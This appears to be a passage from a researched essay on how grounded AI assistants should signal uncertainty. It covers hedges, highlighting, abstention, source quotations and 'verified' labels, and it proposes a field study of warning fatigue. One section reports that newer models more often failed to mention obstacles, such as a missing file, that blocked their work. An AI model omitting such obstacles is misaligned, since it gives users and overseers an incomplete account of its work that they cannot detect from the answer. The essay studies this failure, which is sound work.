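None of the displays of uncertainty improved accuracy. Shaded words made users agree more with both right and wrong answers, by about 6 points each, perhaps because a few red words made the rest look safe. Users who saw the diagram clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches, so it partly replaced the checking it was meant to encourage. One of them did not verify the answers because the tool seemed to summarise all the key information.

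These scores came from the model's word probabilities or its own estimates, which are often overconfident, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to accurate marks. Villavicencio and colleagues also did not test a mark meaning "the source does not mention this", which would be more useful in grounded generation than red shading.

Colour highlighting can instead lower trust. In Li and Aral's experiment, it did so whether it marked only low-confidence text in orange or also marked high-confidence text in green. Adding green did not cancel the effect of the orange, but no group saw green alone, so green on its own might still raise trust.

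Abstention gives users no hedge to misinterpret, but it can discard many good answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) estimates that a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. Out of 100 answers, users would lose at least 38 of the 75 right ones to avoid about 23 of the 25 wrong ones. Hedging would keep all 100 available, but users would gain little if the hedge were so strong that they ignored the answer.

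| Form of warning | What the experiments found | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | No test against having no disclaimer | Gives no help in choosing what to check |
| Hedge in the sentence | Better decisions when people could search | People reject some right answers |
| Number or label | Small effects on trust, no gain in accuracy | People disagree about what it means |
| Mark on part of the answer | No gain in accuracy, and sometimes more agreement with errors | Unmarked text may look safe |
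| Quotation from the source | No separate test | Takes space, and may leave out an exception |
| Abstention | A calculated cost, but no test of users' decisions | Loses right answers |

Quotations remain untested, which is unfortunate because they would remove the main obstacle the Salesforce participants described. Warren and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people engage more with sources when the evidence appears in place, for example in a drop-down panel, than when they have to follow a link. A quotation can still come from an outdated document, so it should include the document's date.

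### One answer, badly and well written

Suppose a visitor asks the lighthouse assistant about access, parking and dogs. The draft contains three claims. This winter's leaflet supports the claim that there is no lift, does not mention parking, and contradicts the claim that dogs are welcome. A bad answer would be:

"There is no lift, parking is free and dogs are welcome. Source: winter leaflet. Verified. AI can make mistakes."

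One citation seems to cover all three claims, and the disclaimer applies equally to each. More caution does not necessarily improve matters:

"I'm not completely sure, but there may be no lift, parking may be free and dogs may be welcome. The museum can confirm all these details."

This version casts doubt on a fact that the leaflet settles and still encourages the visitor to bring a pet. A better answer treats the claims differently:

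"There is no lift. This winter's leaflet allows only assistance dogs. It doesn't mention parking, so ask the museum before you drive."

The supported claim needs no hedge. The system should correct the claim that conflicts with the leaflet, because hedging it to "dogs may be welcome" would only make the error vaguer. It should drop the claim about free parking but mention that the leaflet doesn't cover parking, since the visitor asked and may be planning to drive. If the visitor hadn't asked, it could leave parking out.

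When the source may be wrong, the answer should state the problem: "Last year's leaflet gives a 10 o'clock opening. I couldn't find this winter's hours." None of the experiments compared answers like these, but this one follows their results by leaving reliable claims unhedged and giving the visitor something specific to do.

The word "verified" would be misleading even on an answer that had passed a revision loop, because it would mean only that a verifier had not objected. The loop's final lighthouse answer, which gave a 10 o'clock opening time, would have received the label. So would the cardiology answers, about a fifth of which probably contained an error that the verifier had accepted.

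Most readers would take "verified" to mean more than a match with a source document. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees read even "high confidence" as a sign that the system had done the checking: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which certification labels raised people's trust in an AI system before they used it and made them less vigilant. A label such as "Matches last year's leaflet" is still short, and it lets readers see that the source may be out of date.

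### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI ranks five outcomes in the 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI also wants its models to express uncertainty mainly when that uncertainty should affect what the user does. By that standard, the assistant should mention the missing parking information to a driver but need not hedge about the lift.

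In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to acknowledge what it doesn't know and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic also counts needless caveats as a fault.

A model may not behave as intended. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as asking a focused question when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't reply, the model makes sensible assumptions on routine matters but waits before consequential decisions. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

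The GPT-6.2 result comes from two tests, and the models did about as well as their predecessor on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests. But readers in Park and colleagues' experiment found omissions the hardest errors to notice. If an assistant summarises nine contracts and doesn't mention that it could not open the tenth, readers can't tell from the summary's hedges or citations that one is missing. A separate program could compare the files requested with the files opened and list the missing one in the answer.

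### Whether people would stop noticing

The main objection to this is that people will ignore warnings they see constantly. If 2% of claims were bad, only about 6% of the Leiden verifier's rejections would be right. A user who checked the first 20 claims it marked would probably find one or two errors, and might reasonably conclude that checking them was not worth the time.

The experiments provide little evidence about whether people stop noticing hedges over time, because each measured responses in a single session. Steyvers and colleagues' participants each judged 40 answers, and the strength of the hedges still affected their confidence on average. This suggests that people don't stop noticing hedges within minutes, but they may do so over weeks.

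There is also some evidence that hedging could make people give up on the assistant. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges lowered people's willingness to rely on the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, and one participant called it "very non-committal". Impersonal hedges had no such effect. A developer who worries about losing users may therefore prefer impersonal hedges, even though they did less for accuracy.

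A field study could settle whether warnings lose their effect. It would need a setting where people use a grounded assistant every day and where the right answer can be established later, such as a company's customer service desk. For three months, researchers would randomly assign each employee to one of four versions of the assistant:

- no warnings beyond a general disclaimer
- a hedge on every answer
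- a hedge only on claims with weak support
- the same selective hedges, with a dated quotation from the source

Experts would judge a random sample of the assistant's claims without knowing which version had produced them. The researchers would record how often employees passed wrong claims on to customers, how often they discarded right ones, how long they took and whether they opened the source. If constant hedges reduced errors in the first week but not in the twelfth, while selective hedges still reduced them in the twelfth, the objection would apply to constant hedging but not to warnings in general.

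Suppose employees pass on 60% of wrong answers without a useful warning and 50% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 390 wrong answers per group. If 5% of answers were wrong, they would need about 7,800 answers per group for each period compared. They would need still more because each employee contributes many answers. A large service desk could produce that many in a few weeks. The study should continue after the novelty has worn off, because a warning that works only in its first week would look like a success in every experiment described here.
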